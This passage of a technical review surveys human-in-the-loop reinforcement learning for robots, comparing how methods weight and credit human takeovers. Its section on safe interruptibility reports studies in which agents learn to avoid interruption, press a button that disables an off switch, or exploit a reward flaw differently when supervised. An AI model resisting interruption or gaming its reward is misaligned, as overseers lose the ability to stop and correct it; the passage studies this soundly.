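Here ψ(s,a) is the normalized layer and w holds the final weights. The value of an untried action can't exceed the size of w, so it is unlikely to be far above the values that the data support. Unlike an imitation term, this bound doesn't pull the agent towards the human's actions. On three robot-hand tasks, RLPD did better with only 22 human demonstrations than earlier methods had with the full data. Without layer normalization, it made no progress on any of the three tasks.

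RLPD also makes many updates for each environment step. Without an imitation term, a reward at the end of a demonstration affects the value estimates of earlier states only through bootstrapping, one step at a time, so learning from it takes many updates. That many updates on the same data can make the critic overfit, so RLPD trains ten critics. It computes each target from one or two of them chosen at random, using the lower estimate when there are two, and trains the actor on the average of all ten. Using the lower of two estimates counteracts overestimation, but it was too pessimistic on some of the hardest tasks, where a single random critic worked better.

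Across 21 simulated tasks, RLPD matched or beat the best earlier methods, in one case by a factor of 2.5. In the maze tasks, the prior data contained only suboptimal routes that the agent had to combine, and RLPD solved all of the mazes in less than a third of the steps allowed to earlier methods. These experiments had no takeovers, and the agent could try any action its critic overvalued.

### HIL-SERL's losses and its two buffers

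HIL-SERL applies RLPD to real robots and adds takeovers. Its losses are

critic loss = average of [ Q(s,a) − (r + γ Q(s′,a′)) ]², with a′ drawn from the actor

actor loss = −average of [ Q(s,ã) + α · entropy of π(·|s) ], with ã drawn from the actor

The target uses a slowly updated copy of the critic. The second term of the actor loss rewards entropy, a measure of how spread out the actor's choices are, so that the agent keeps exploring.

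The human's action appears only in the critic loss. The actor loss uses only the state from a human transition, so if the human braked at A, the actor still trains at A towards the action with the highest critic value. A correction can therefore change the agent's behaviour only by changing the critic's values, whereas the cloning term in the previous section acts on the actor directly.

Luo and colleagues train a separate critic for opening and closing the gripper. It assigns values to "open", "close" and "stay", and the robot takes the action with the highest value. They train this critic with a one-step Q-learning loss that has no margin term.

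As described earlier, takeover steps go into both buffers and agent steps into only one. This makes the method uniform in its loss but not in its sampling. Suppose a run has 3,000 demonstration steps, 1,000 takeover steps and 20,000 agent steps. The demonstration buffer then holds 4,000 steps and the other buffer 21,000. Since each supplies half of the batch, the chances of filling any one place in a batch are

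a given takeover step: ½ · 1/4,000 + ½ · 1/21,000 ≈ 0.000149

a given agent step: ½ · 1/21,000 ≈ 0.000024

Training draws each takeover step 1 + 21,000/4,000 = 6.25 times as often as each agent step. This ratio changes during a run. In the table, the human data stays fixed while the agent practises for longer.

| Agent steps | Draws of a takeover step per draw of an agent step | Human share of the batch |
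|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1.5 | 75% |
| 20,000 | 6.25 | 52% |
| 100,000 | 26.25 | 50% |

As the agent keeps practicing, old corrections gain weight relative to any single step it takes. Song and colleagues recommend keeping the share of prior data in each batch fixed so that the critic doesn't forget it.

Heavier sampling differs from imitation in its effect on poor corrections. If the human brakes when steering would have been better, drawing that step 6.25 times as often makes the critic's estimate settle at 0.5 sooner, but doesn't raise the estimate. If the critic stored a separate value for each state and action, sampling frequency would affect only the speed of learning. A neural network shares parameters across states, so it fits the most frequently drawn states best, possibly at the expense of others.

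### Choosing the sampling weights deliberately

HIL-SERL's weights follow from its storage rule and have nothing to do with how useful a particular correction is. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Prioritized Experience-based Reinforcement Learning with Human Guidance for Autonomous Driving*, instead let the critic decide how often to replay each human step:

priority = |δ| + ε + exp[ Q(s,a_H) − Q(s,π(s)) ]

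Here δ is the gap between the step's value and its target, and ε is a small constant. The exponential term, which agent steps don't get, compares the human's action with what the agent would do now. If the agent would drive on at A and the critic correctly values that at 0, braking gets a bonus of e^0.5 ≈ 1.65. Once the agent has learned to steer, the bonus falls to e^−0.3 ≈ 0.74. The bonus therefore shrinks for corrections of mistakes the agent no longer makes.

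The bonus depends on the critic being right. If the critic wrongly values driving on at 0.9, the bonus for braking is only e^−0.4 ≈ 0.67, so the correction is replayed less often when the agent most needs it. The bonus is also always positive, so a poor human action still gets more weight than an agent step with the same δ.

Wu and colleagues report that their method learned faster than several earlier human-guided methods in two simulated driving tasks, with a model of human behaviour replacing the person in the training comparisons. The method as a whole doesn't treat all transitions alike, because it trains the actor to imitate the human's actions and penalises takeovers in the reward. Its priority formula could be used without the imitation or the penalty.

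Deng, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *E2HiL*, start from HIL-SERL and remove some steps from the actor's loss, while the critic still trains on the full batch. They are concerned that the actor may settle on one way of acting too early. For each state in the batch, they draw eight actions from the actor and estimate how much an update there would change its entropy:

change in entropy ≈ −η · Cov[ log π(a|s), π(a|s) · A(s,a) ]

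A(s,a) is the action's advantage, including the bonus for variety. If the actor already favours actions with high advantages, the covariance is large and the update narrows its choices sharply. Deng and colleagues discard the 10% of steps with the largest estimated effect on entropy, whether they raise or lower it, and the 5% with the smallest effect, which contribute little.

Most of the discarded steps came from takeovers. In one training run, the average size of the covariance was 10.3 for takeover steps and 0.2 for agent steps. On six tasks with one robot arm, selecting steps this way raised the average success rate from 66.7% with HIL-SERL to 84.2%, and the share of steps under human control fell from 59.4% to 50.0%. Discarding the same number of steps at random didn't give a comparable gain on the task where the researchers tried it.

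Giving human data more weight is therefore not always better, even when the human is competent. But the filter uses actions drawn from the actor, so it measures how strongly a state would affect the actor, not whether the human acted well there.

### HIL-SERL's results on real robots

Luo and colleagues trained HIL-SERL on twelve tasks, including inserting memory cards, assembling furniture and fitting a timing belt. It succeeded in all 100 trials of every task. Most tasks took 1 to 2.5 hours of training, and the timing belt took six. The imitation baseline averaged 49.7% success. It was also slower, averaging 9.6 seconds per attempt against 5.4 for HIL-SERL. Discounting makes finishing sooner worth more, whereas a policy trained by imitation tends to copy the human's pace.

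On ten of the tasks the baseline was HG-DAgger, with the same number of episodes and a similar number of takeovers. On the other two, whipping a block out of a Jenga tower and flipping an object in a pan, takeovers were impractical, so the baseline cloned 50 or 200 full demonstrations. The gap varied widely:

| Task | Imitation | HIL-SERL |
|---|---|---|
| Clipping a cable | 95% | 100% |
| Inserting a solid-state drive | 79% | 100% |
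| Assembling a car dashboard | 41% | 100% |
| Inserting a memory card | 29% | 100% |
| Fitting a timing belt | 2% | 100% |

This is strong evidence that learning from outcomes can get more out of takeovers than copying them does. It doesn't show that a uniform update beats a hybrid loss, because HG-DAgger uses no rewards at all. For that question, the comparisons on three tasks with other methods that combine demonstrations and reinforcement learning are more useful:

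| Method | Memory card | Dashboard | Flipping |
|---|---|---|---|
| HIL-SERL | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| HIL-SERL's update, 200 demonstrations, no takeovers | 48% | 0% | 100% |
| DAPG (pulls the actor towards demonstrations) | 8% | 18% | 72% |
| IBRL (combines a cloned and a learned policy) | 75% | 0% | 95% |
| Residual RL (learns adjustments to a cloned policy) | 0% | 0% | 97% |

DAPG is the closest of these to a hybrid loss. Luo and colleagues attribute its low scores to the pull towards the demonstrations, which keeps the robot close to cloning's performance. But DAPG had 200 demonstrations and no takeovers, so it should be compared with the second row. The uniform update did better there on the memory card and on flipping, while DAPG did better on the dashboard. HIL-SERL's large lead over all of them depends on the takeovers, at least on the memory card and the dashboard. With neither demonstrations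 nor takeovers, the robot failed every time.

None of these methods combined the same takeovers with an imitation term, so the effect of omitting that term remains unmeasured. Later experiments by other groups, including Deng and colleagues, also found HIL-SERL slower to learn and less reliable than this.

### What the uniform update needs in place of a good human

Without an assumption that the human acts well, everything depends on the reward, the critic and the agent's own practice.

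HIL-SERL's reward comes from a classifier that labels camera images as success or failure. Luo and colleagues train it on about 200 images of success and 1,000 of failure, and it is generally more than 95% accurate. Even rare errors matter because the classifier runs at every step. If it mislabelled 1% of failure images as successes, independently, a failed episode of 100 steps would have a 63% chance of at least one false success. In practice, the errors cluster around similar-looking situations, which is worse in one respect because the agent can learn to seek those situations out. An imitation term would at least pull the agent back towards what the human did. Luo and colleagues collect more examples of mislabelled images to correct the classifier.

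The critic has to estimate values well enough to compare the human's actions with the agent's. Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long takeovers ending in success lead it to overestimate them, especially early in training.

The need for practice is the hardest to reconcile with supervision. As the previous section explained, a car whose supervisor always takes over at A can't correct an inflated value for an action it never carries out. Suppose the critic's estimate starts at 0.9 for continuing, has settled at 0.5 for braking, and is lower for steering. The actor proposes to continue at every visit, and each takeover only adds another record of braking, whose value the critic already predicts correctly.

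Sampling the braking records more often doesn't help, since it only repeats them. The error also makes the car more likely to get into danger, because the target for driving fast at P becomes 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, well above the 0.3 for driving slowly. The car seems to manage under supervision, but once the human leaves, it drives fast at P, continues at A and crashes.

RLPD's safeguards don't reliably help. Layer normalization prevents extreme values, but 0.9 isn't extreme, only slightly above the 0.8 that steering earns. Suppose two critics value "continue" at 1.4 and 0.4. Using the lower estimate reduces the target for driving fast to 0.36, which is still more than 0.3. The actor trains on the average of the two estimates, 0.9, so it still proposes to continue.

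A strong enough imitation term would make the car brake at A even without data on "continue", but with the uniform update the car has to crash first. With a learning rate of 0.5, one crash lowers the estimated value of "continue" to 0.45, less than the value of braking. With a learning rate of 0.1, it takes six crashes for the estimate to fall below the value of braking.

Real supervision is seldom this complete. People sometimes react too late, and a network may apply what it learned from failures to similar states. Luo and colleagues also found that the robot improved faster when the operator made specific corrections and otherwise let it explore. Exploration gives the critic evidence about the agent's own choices.

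*UniIntervene++* (Lin, Deng and colleagues, 2026) builds such practice into the training schedule. It keeps HIL-SERL's update and storage rule but replaces most of the human's work with automatic controllers, whose steps count as demonstrations. At intervals, the agent must act for a stretch without the controllers' help. These stretches grow longer after repeated successes and shorter after safety failures. On five real tasks, the method averaged 89.67% success with a human in control for 0.77% of the steps, compared with 83.67% and 54.03% for HIL-SERL. The automatic controllers probably account for much of the reduction in human effort, and the unassisted stretches for only part of the improvement. A person can still end a stretch that becomes dangerous, so an action that always triggers a rescue is still never tested without one.

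## How value passes between the agent's steps and the human's

If a critic has no data on a dangerous action, its value estimate for the step before that action is also unreliable. In the driving example, the car drove fast at P, received a reward of 0 and arrived at A, where the human braked and earned 0.5. The pre-takeover step is therefore (P, fast, 0, A). Its observed reward is 0 under every method, so the estimated value of driving fast depends on whether the update uses the action the car would have taken at A or the one the human took.

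### Four targets for the same step

Suppose the car's own policy at A is still to continue, which earns 0. Four updates then give these targets for driving fast:

| Update | What follows "fast" in the target | Target | Better choice at P |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning with correct values | the best action, steering (0.8) | 0.72 | fast |
| Actor-critic | the policy's own action, continuing (0) | 0 | slow |
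| Sarsa | the action the car carried out, braking (0.5) | 0.45 | fast |
| Multi-step return | the reward that followed, from braking (0.5) | 0.45 | fast |

Driving slowly earns 0.3. The first target is right for a car that will steer at A, as a car with correct Q-learning values does. The second sends the car down the slow route, which is right if the car would crash at A. The last two make driving fast look better than driving slowly because a human was there to brake. A car that has learned to drive toward the obstacle and rely on the human to brake earns 0 if it still continues at A once the human leaves.

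Langlois and Everitt (2021), in *How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified*, state the general rule that a policy should not learn to depend on a supervisor's overrides if they happen in training but not in deployment. A target of 0.45 would be correct if the car could brake at A by itself, but Sarsa and the multi-step return produce 0.45 whether or not it can.

The actor-critic target also has a drawback, because it treats the human's steps in the same way. Suppose a rescue takes three precise movements, none of which the agent can do yet, and then gives a reward of 1. The critic learns that the third movement is worth 1. The target for the second movement assumes that the agent acts next, so it stays at 0 until the agent can do the third. The target for the first likewise stays at 0 until the agent can do the second. A good rescue can therefore look worthless for a while, and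 the agent learns its movements in reverse order.

### Returns that run through a takeover

Multi-step returns avoid this delay by using the rewards that actually followed. DQfD's 10-step return is

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ⁹r₉ + γ¹⁰ max over a of Q(s₁₀, a)

Hester and colleagues' DQfD does not correct its ten-step return for actions that the current policy would not take. In the return for the agent's last step before a takeover, nine of the ten rewards can come from the human's steps. DQfD also trains on one-step targets, which can dilute the effect of the human's rewards on that step's value. Suppose a critic had an accurate one-step target of 0 for "fast" and a multi-step target of 0.45. With equal weights, the value of "fast" would be 0.225, below the 0.3 for driving slowly, so the car would drive slowly. It would drive fast if the multi-step target had more than two-thirds of the weight.

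Training on whole recorded returns lets the most value pass between the human's steps and the agent's. *ReF-HIL* (2026) describes the Max-Q method as training on these returns to preserve guidance from outcomes that were achieved. A return that starts before a takeover gives the agent's earlier steps full credit for the human's success.

One remedy is to end the sum at the handover and bootstrap from there with the agent's own next action. The target for a step three steps before the takeover would then use three rewards instead of ten. In the driving example, this brings the target for "fast" back to 0, provided the critic's value for continuing is correct.

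*ROVE*, the humanoid project, keeps multi-step targets but adds a large failure penalty inside the takeover so that the robot's earlier steps don't get credit for the human's eventual success. Lengthening the targets from 16 steps to 50 cut success at erasing a whiteboard from 80% to 65%, a difference of three trials with 20 trials per setting. *ROVE* attributes the drop to long targets responding too little to local progress, which is a different problem from misplaced credit.

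### Takeovers in the middle of an action chunk

Many current robot policies choose a short sequence of movements at once, called an action chunk. The critic in *BEE* values a whole chunk of K movements. Its target adds up the K rewards and then bootstraps from the next chunk that the current policy would choose. This is in effect a one-step target with longer steps, although it resembles a multi-step return. The K rewards all come from the single action that the critic is valuing, since that action includes all K movements.

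That holds only if the stored chunk is the one the robot carried out. *BEE* handles takeovers at the boundaries between chunks, so each chunk comes entirely from either the agent or the human. In its phone-charging task, with ten movements per chunk and 30 movements a second, a boundary comes three times a second.

A system that lets the human take over at any moment should store the movements that were actually executed. Suppose the agent plans ten movements and the human takes over after four. The executed sequence, four movements by the agent and six by the human, is valid data about what that sequence does, even though neither of them would have chosen all of it. If the system stored the agent's original ten movements instead, the critic would wrongly credit the six that never happened with the results of the human's six.

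*BEE* criticises an earlier method, RL Token, for a related substitution. RL Token trains an actor to refine proposals from a large pre-trained model. When a human intervenes, it stores the correction in place of the model's proposal, so the actor practises refining human actions even though it receives only the model's proposals in deployment. *BEE* stores both, and it averaged 91.2% success over four tasks, compared with 57.5% for RL Token with the same amount of practice data. *BEE* also constrains the policy with a model of the corrections, so storing both may explain only part of the gap.

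### Why long, successful rescues inflate the critic

Luo and colleagues warn that repeated long, successful takeovers can lead to overestimation, which can also make training unstable. Their warning is puzzling at first because HIL-SERL uses the actor-critic target, which was 0 in the table.

A likely explanation is that the neural network estimates values for actions missing from its data using the actions it has seen. Every record from A shows braking, worth 0.5. With no example of continuing, the critic may give continuing a similar value. The target for "fast" is then 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, the same as Sarsa's. The update still uses the action the agent would take next, but the critic's value for that action comes from the result of the human's braking.

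In a long takeover this can happen at every step. The human's last movement succeeds and earns a reward of 1. The target for the movement before it uses the action the actor would choose in the state where the human made that last movement. The critic only has data on the human's movement there, and may rate the actor's choice almost as highly. The reward can therefore pass back through the whole rescue and into the agent's own steps. With γ = 0.98 and a rescue of 50 steps, the agent's last step before the takeover could reach a value of 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, even if the agent would almost never succeed from there alone.

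This would also explain why the problem is worst early in training, when the actor differs most from the human and has made few attempts of its own in those states. After a short correction, the agent has to finish the task itself, and its failures give the critic the missing data. A bonus for takeovers would pass back to earlier steps in the same way, so Teegavarapu and colleagues confine theirs to a second critic, which bootstraps from a critic trained only on the task reward.

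Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Preference-Calibrated Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning for Robotic Manipulation*, looked for this inflation on a real robot arm. They took successful episodes that included a takeover and picked out the stretches before it where the robot had gone wrong. On five tasks, HIL-SERL's critic overestimated the return that followed the steps in those stretches by 0.019 to 0.114 on average.

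That return already includes the human's rescue, so the gap to what the robot would have earned alone could be much larger. The comparison isn't conclusive, though, because the recorded episodes include time lost to the mistake, which lowers their discounted returns. A policy that has since improved might really earn more from the same point.

Their method, PACT, lowers the critic's targets on these stretches. A small network learns from 20 demonstrations to estimate how far the task has progressed, and a drop in its estimate before a takeover marks the start of a bad stretch. At the takeover itself, PACT compares the critic's values for the agent's action and the human's:

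correction = max( Q(s, a_agent) − Q(s, a_human), 0 )

It subtracts the full correction from the target at the end of the bad stretch but only about 5% of the correction at the start, where the evidence against the agent's actions is weaker.

In the driving example, if the critic wrongly values continuing at 0.9 and correctly values braking at 0.5, the correction of 0.4 lowers the target for "fast" from 0.81 to 0.41, which is still more than 0.3. If the critic values continuing at 0.4, it already ranks the two actions correctly, so PACT subtracts nothing and the target stays at 0.36. The car drives fast in both cases. The correction removes a contradiction between the critic and the human's choice, but it contains no information about what would have happened without the human. Liu and colleagues describe it as a directional correction, not a precise target. *ReF-HIL* adds that human actions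 can remain undervalued even when the critic ranks them correctly.

PACT still worked much better than HIL-SERL in experiments, raising average success from 58.0% to 82.5% and cutting the share of steps under human control from 47.1% to 32.3%. PACT also pulls the actor towards the human's action and away from the agent's, so it does more than apply a uniform update with better targets. On the one task where each part was removed separately, success after 30 minutes was 90% with both parts, 80% without the actor term and 60% without the critic correction. Misplaced credit therefore seems to have mattered more there than the lack of imitation.

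### Safe interruptibility

Earlier research examined the same leak of value between the human's steps and the agent's, but out of concern that an agent might learn to avoid being stopped. *Safely Interruptible Agents* (Orseau and Armstrong, 2016) gives the example of a warehouse robot that receives a reward of 0.6 for sorting boxes indoors and 1 for carrying boxes in from outside. It rains half the time, and a human then has to shut the robot down and carry it inside, for a reward of 0. If the robot learns from these interruptions as though they were part of the job, carrying boxes yields an average reward of about 0.5, so the robot stays indoors.

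They propose treating the interruption as a temporary change in the agent's policy, and not as something the world does to the agent:

executed policy = θ · g(s) · π_H(a|s) + (1 − θ · g(s)) · π(a|s)

Here π_H is the policy imposed during an interruption, and π is the agent's own policy. The function g(s), between 0 and 1, indicates whether the agent should be interrupted in state s. For example, it can be 1 when the operator has sent a stop signal and 0 otherwise. The rule is the same as the HG-DAgger switching rule described earlier, except that it adds θ, which caps the probability that an interruption takes effect. Together, g and θ set how likely the agent is to be interrupted once someone has pressed the stop button, not how likely someone is to press it.

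An agent is safely interruptible if, for any g and any π_H, there is some schedule of θ rising to 1 under which π eventually does as well as the best policy for a world without interruptions. The agent must eventually act as if nobody will interrupt it again. It should neither avoid interruptions nor seek them, and the car that relies on rescue fails because it seeks them.

Q-learning meets the definition because its target uses the value of the best next action, whether the agent or the human acted. The proof relies on the convergence conditions from the previous section, above all that the agent keeps trying every action in every state. θ therefore has to start below 1, because if interruptions always took effect at A, the car would never try its own actions there. One schedule that works is to explore at random with probability 1/√n on the n-th visit to a state and to set θ = 1 − 1/√n.

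The guarantee applies only in the long run. Suppose the human calls for braking on every visit to A, and the car currently prefers to continue. With three actions, the chance that it steers on the n-th visit is 1/√n · 1/√n · 1/3 = 1/(3n). The sum of these chances grows without limit, as the proof requires, but the car would steer only about 3.3 times on average in the first 10,000 visits. In those visits, the interruption would fail to take effect about 200 times, and each time the car might crash. No safety driver would accept such a schedule, so a road test would lack the guarantee even with Q-learning.

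Sarsa fails the definition of safe interruptibility because it learns the value of what the agent does, interruptions included. Orseau and Armstrong show this in a two-state example with a discount factor of 0.5. In the first state, the agent can stay and earn 0.9 per step, or move to the second state and earn 1 for the move and then 1 for every step it stays there. Without interruptions, moving is worth 2 and staying is worth 1.8. If a human interrupts at least half the time in the second state, and the agent gets a reward of 0 each time, moving is worth no more than 1.75. The agent then stays in the first state, where it is never interrupted.

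Safe Sarsa makes a small fix to the Sarsa target by drawing the next action from the agent's own policy instead of using the action that was carried out. HIL-SERL's critic also takes its next action, a′, from the actor. The same change would not fix DQfD's 10-step return, because that return includes the rewards received during the interruption.

### Tests with an off switch

Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017), in *AI Safety Gridworlds*, tested this in a small simulated warehouse. The agent's path to a goal worth 50 crosses a tile that, half the time, holds it there until the episode ends. Each step subtracts 1 from the return. The agent can switch the interruption off by taking a detour to press a button. *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026) gives the returns as 42 for the direct route without an interruption and 38 for the detour. With episodes of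 100 steps, an interrupted run returns −100, so the direct route averages about −29. An agent that counts interruptions as part of the task therefore has a strong reason to press the button.

As the theory predicts, A2C, an on-policy method, learned to press it, and Rainbow, an elaborate form of Q-learning, did not. Rainbow's result depended on two changes to the algorithm. First, Leike and colleagues made it learn from the action that was carried out instead of the one it had proposed. Otherwise, in the driving example, the car would record "continue" at A with the 0.5 from braking and learn that continuing is worth 0.5. Second, they switched off Rainbow's multi-step returns, because these bring back some on-policy behaviour. In another gridworld, where a bottle of whisky makes the agent's later moves partly random, three-step returns were enough for the agent to learn to avoid the bottle.

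Langlois and Everitt repeated the off-switch test with four algorithms. Q-learning and a version of Sarsa that takes a′ from its own policy did not press the button. Ordinary Sarsa did, as did an evolution strategy, which searches for the policy with the highest total reward. Both versions of Sarsa are on-policy, so the source of a′ matters more than whether a method is on-policy or off-policy.

Langlois and Everitt also found that ignoring overrides has a drawback. The two algorithms that left the button alone drank the whisky. In a third test, a supervisor aborted the main task, with a penalty of 3, whenever a simulation showed that the agent would exploit a flaw in the reward. Q-learning learned nothing from being stopped and kept trying to exploit the flaw, although doing the task as intended would have earned 2. The evolution strategy learned to behave as intended in the simulation and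 exploit the flaw in the real task. Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning is arguably preferable here because the supervisor can easily see its failure.

In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) later gave the off-switch task to four language models with no training on it. Two scored well on the safety measure, which counts only uninterrupted episodes, and two scored badly. The best scorer had mistaken the interruption tile for an object to collect and walked into it. No value learning took place, so the result is not evidence for or against any of the updates above.

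### What an imitation term does to this property

Under Orseau and Armstrong's definition of safe interruptibility, the agent's final policy has to be equally good whatever π_H is. They do not discuss imitation, but their definition implies that a hybrid loss is not safely interruptible in general, even if its reinforcement-learning part is. The imitation term pulls the policy towards π_H in exactly the states where the human took over, and with a fixed weight λ the pull never fades. If λ falls to zero during training, safe interruptibility can return in the long run.

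Whether this matters depends on why the human took over. If the human steers around the obstacle to show the car how to do it, the learned policy should depend on what the human did. Imitation also corrects the credit for the step before the takeover, because the target of 0.45 is correct once cloning has taught the car to brake at A by itself.

By contrast, the human who shuts down the warehouse robot in the rain is not showing it how to carry boxes. A cloning term would still pull the robot's policy towards stopping outdoors, even on dry days if its sensors can't detect rain. Under a uniform update with a′ from the robot's own policy, the shutdown counts only as a step where stopping outdoors earned 0, and the robot can go on carrying boxes.

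The flag I records only that a human acted, so it can't separate these cases. A second flag for plain stops, perhaps set by a separate button, would let the system switch off the imitation term on those steps and still use them to train the critic.

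## Applying the imitation term only where the human seems reliable

With a fixed weight λ, the agent imitates every takeover equally strongly, although a single takeover can contain both a skilful recovery and some fumbling. Several methods therefore calculate a separate weight for each state during training. Some use the critic to compare the human's action with the agent's. Others measure how consistently the human acts.

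### Letting the critic switch imitation off

The oldest of these rules comes from work on full demonstrations. Nair, McGrew and colleagues (2017), in *Overcoming Exploration in Reinforcement Learning with Demonstrations*, trained a simulated robot arm to stack blocks using 100 demonstrations recorded in virtual reality. The demonstrations were imperfect, and a plain cloning term would have tied the actor to them permanently. Their Q-filter keeps the term only where the critic values the human's action above the actor's:

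actor loss = average of [ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ · I · F · ‖π(s) − a_H‖² ]

F is 1 if Q(s,a_H) > Q(s,π(s)) and 0 otherwise.

In the driving example, the human brakes at A, and braking there is worth 0.5. If the critic's values are correct, F is 1 as long as the car would continue (worth 0), so the car learns to brake. Once it has learned to steer (worth 0.8), F is 0 and the imitation term no longer pushes it toward braking.

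Now suppose the critic is early in training and wrongly values continuing at 0.9. F is again 0, so the filter removes the pull towards braking when the car needs to brake. Overestimates like this are also the most likely errors, because training moves the actor towards actions with high estimated values, including those whose estimates are too high.

In block stacking, the filter sped up learning when the robot received a reward only for finishing a stack of three. The full method reached 99% success on this task, compared with 1% for cloning and 0% for reinforcement learning without demonstrations. On taller stacks, where the robot also received a reward for each block placed, the filter gave mixed results. Nair and colleagues also tried starting from a cloned actor and an untrained critic. Training with the untrained critic destroyed the actor's skill in the first round, and the robot ended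 up no better than with cloning alone.

Later projects had the same problem. *Learning Complicated Manipulation Skills via Deterministic Policy with Limited Demonstrations* (2023) compared the filter with an imitation weight that declines over time, and the filter did worse in every test. The paper attributes this to the critic's early misjudgements and the abrupt switch between imitating and not imitating. *SCAPE* (2021) used the filter but notes that this switching tends to make the actor's updates oscillate.

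One remedy is to switch imitation off only when the agent's action looks clearly better. *A Framework for Learning from Demonstration with Minimal Human Effort* (2023) keeps the cloning term as long as

Q(s,a_H) > Q(s,π(s)) − ε · |Q(s,π(s))|

ε must exceed 0.44 to keep the car imitating when the critic wrongly values continuing at 0.9. But any ε above 0.375 also keeps it imitating when steering has its true value of 0.8. So an ε large enough to cover the critic's mistake also prevents the improvement that the filter was meant to allow.

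*Max-Q Selective Imitation for Human-in-the-Loop Online Robot Learning* keeps the hard switch, arguing that a soft mixture would keep pulling the policy towards stored actions after the policy had improved on them. Its actor imitates either a stored action or its own current action, whichever the critic values more. If the critic values the actor's own action more, the actor already minimises the loss and doesn't change. The critic's estimates therefore never move the actor towards an action that is neither in the buffer nor its own current choice. However, if a car's policy were already to continue, and the critic valued continuing at 0.9 and the stored action lower, the policy would not change.

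### SiLRI: measuring how much the human varies

Zhao and colleagues judge reliability by how consistently the human acts, a signal that doesn't depend on the critic. They argue that people act consistently when a movement is easy for them and inconsistently when it requires precision. Their method, SiLRI, keeps the agent close to the human where the human is consistent and relies more on the critic elsewhere.

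First, a network learns to predict the human's actions. For each state it outputs a mean action β(s) and a standard deviation σ(s), and it is trained to minimise −log β(a|s) over the human's steps. It starts with 500 updates on 20 demonstrations, then gets a round of updates after every 50 new samples. More frequent updates could shrink σ to almost zero.

SiLRI applies its imitation term to the whole batch, because its model of the human can estimate what the human would do in any state. The flag I only determines which steps that model learns from, so in states where only the agent has acted, the actor imitates the model's extrapolation.

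The agent then maximises its return subject to a limit in every state:

‖π(s) − β(s)‖ ≤ κ · σ(s)

To enforce the limit, Zhao and colleagues use a Lagrange multiplier, a penalty weight that rises while a constraint is violated and falls while it holds. A separate network outputs a multiplier λ(s) for each state and learns by minimising

−λ(s) · [ ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² − 6σ(s) − 0.1 ]

Here κ is 6, the number of dimensions of the arm's movement, and the 0.1 is extra room. This working version limits the squared distance, so the agent can differ even from a perfectly consistent human by a distance of about 0.32, when each dimension runs from −1 to 1.

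Finally, the actor minimises

[ −Q(s, π(s)) + λ(s) · ‖π(s) − β(s)‖² ] / (1 + λ(s))

As λ(s) approaches 0, the actor's loss reduces to −Q(s, π(s)), which is ordinary reinforcement learning. As λ(s) grows without bound, the loss approaches ‖π(s) − β(s)‖², which is pure cloning of the modelled human. The division stops large multipliers from producing huge updates. For the same reason, the multiplier network's learning rate is a hundredth of the other networks'. The critic's loss has no imitation term.

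In the earlier steering example, where the critic favours 10 degrees and the human steers by 4, the multiplier settles as follows.

| Permitted distance from the human | Multiplier λ settles at | Car steers by |
|---|---|---|
| 2 degrees | 2 | 6 degrees |
| 5 degrees | 0.2 | 9 degrees |
| 6 degrees or more | 0 | 10 degrees |

Zhao and colleagues plot the multiplier for two tasks. On both, its average quickly rose above 1 and later settled around 0.3, which gives the reinforcement-learning part about three quarters of the weight.

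### SiLRI on real robots

Zhao and colleagues trained two robot arms on eight tasks, including closing a bin, folding a rag and inserting a USB plug. Training lasted 40 to 65 minutes per task. They compared SiLRI with HIL-SERL, which has no imitation term, with ConRFT, which has a fixed one, and with HG-DAgger, which only imitates. SiLRI needed at least 50% less time than HIL-SERL to reach 90% success, a difference of 18 minutes. In the ICML 2026 conference version, they report the same speed-up on nine tasks.

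To the researchers' surprise, HG-DAgger was the fastest method for the first ten minutes, but its performance then declined. On the task of hanging a decorative knot, its success rate during training fell to 40% as more poor corrections came in. The table shows successes out of 15 for the four tasks that Zhao and colleagues tested after training.

| Task | HG-DAgger | HIL-SERL | ConRFT | SiLRI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
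| Closing a bin | 14 | 14 | 15 | 15 |
| Pushing a T-shaped block | 8 | 4 | 7 | 10 |
| Hanging a knot | 8 | 0 | 0 | 15 |
| Picking up a spoon | 13 | 7 | 13 | 13 |

The knot accounts for most of SiLRI's lead over ConRFT and HG-DAgger. On the other three tasks, SiLRI was at most two successes ahead of the next best method, which could be chance. ConRFT had hung a similar knot every time in its developers' own experiments. Zhao and colleagues attribute the zeros to the larger space the robot had to explore. Objects could move by up to 30 cm in each direction, compared with less than 10 cm in earlier work, and the gripper could rotate freely. A method that relies mostly on its critic has to gather its own experience across that space, while an imitation term narrows the search from the start.

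When the researchers moved the knot just before the robot reached it, SiLRI succeeded in only 8 of 15 attempts, mainly because the gripper failed to close. SiLRI trained the gripper by plain imitation, not with its adaptive scheme.

All the methods also relied on a rule about when to help. The operator completed the first three to five episodes and was then supposed to let the robot fail the first time it went badly off course. The operator stepped in at a given place only if the robot went wrong there twice. This gave the critic some unassisted failures that constant supervision would have prevented.

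Zhao and colleagues then changed the actor's loss on the bin task. Without the imitation term, the robot took about 13 minutes longer to reach a level similar to full SiLRI's. Without the reinforcement-learning term, it had some success after ten minutes and then did much worse. With a constant λ of 0.5, it improved as quickly as with full SiLRI at first and worked unaided after ten minutes, but its success rate dropped after it received more poor corrections.

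On this task, imitation made learning faster without improving the final result, and keeping its weight constant did harm later. The experiment can't show that the weight has to differ between states, because SiLRI's average weight also fell over time, and a single weight for all states that fell on the same schedule might have done as well.

Other groups have since compared their own methods with SiLRI. In the experiments by Mo and colleagues, SiLRI succeeded in 66% of attempts at moving a sandbag, compared with 16% for HIL-SERL, and it also did better on the two other tasks. *ReF-HIL* reports 55% for SiLRI and 17% for HIL-SERL at pushing a T-shaped block, but plain imitation with HG-DAgger reached 87% and beat SiLRI on all five of that paper's tasks. In *BEE*, SiLRI and HIL-SERL both scored 0% on two longer tasks while the operator controlled more than 90% of the steps. Both methods had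 to learn from scratch, and fewer than a hundred episodes were too few for tasks that take up to a minute. SiLRI's advantage over HIL-SERL therefore seems to hold up across laboratories, unlike its advantage over plain imitation.

### When consistency is a poor guide

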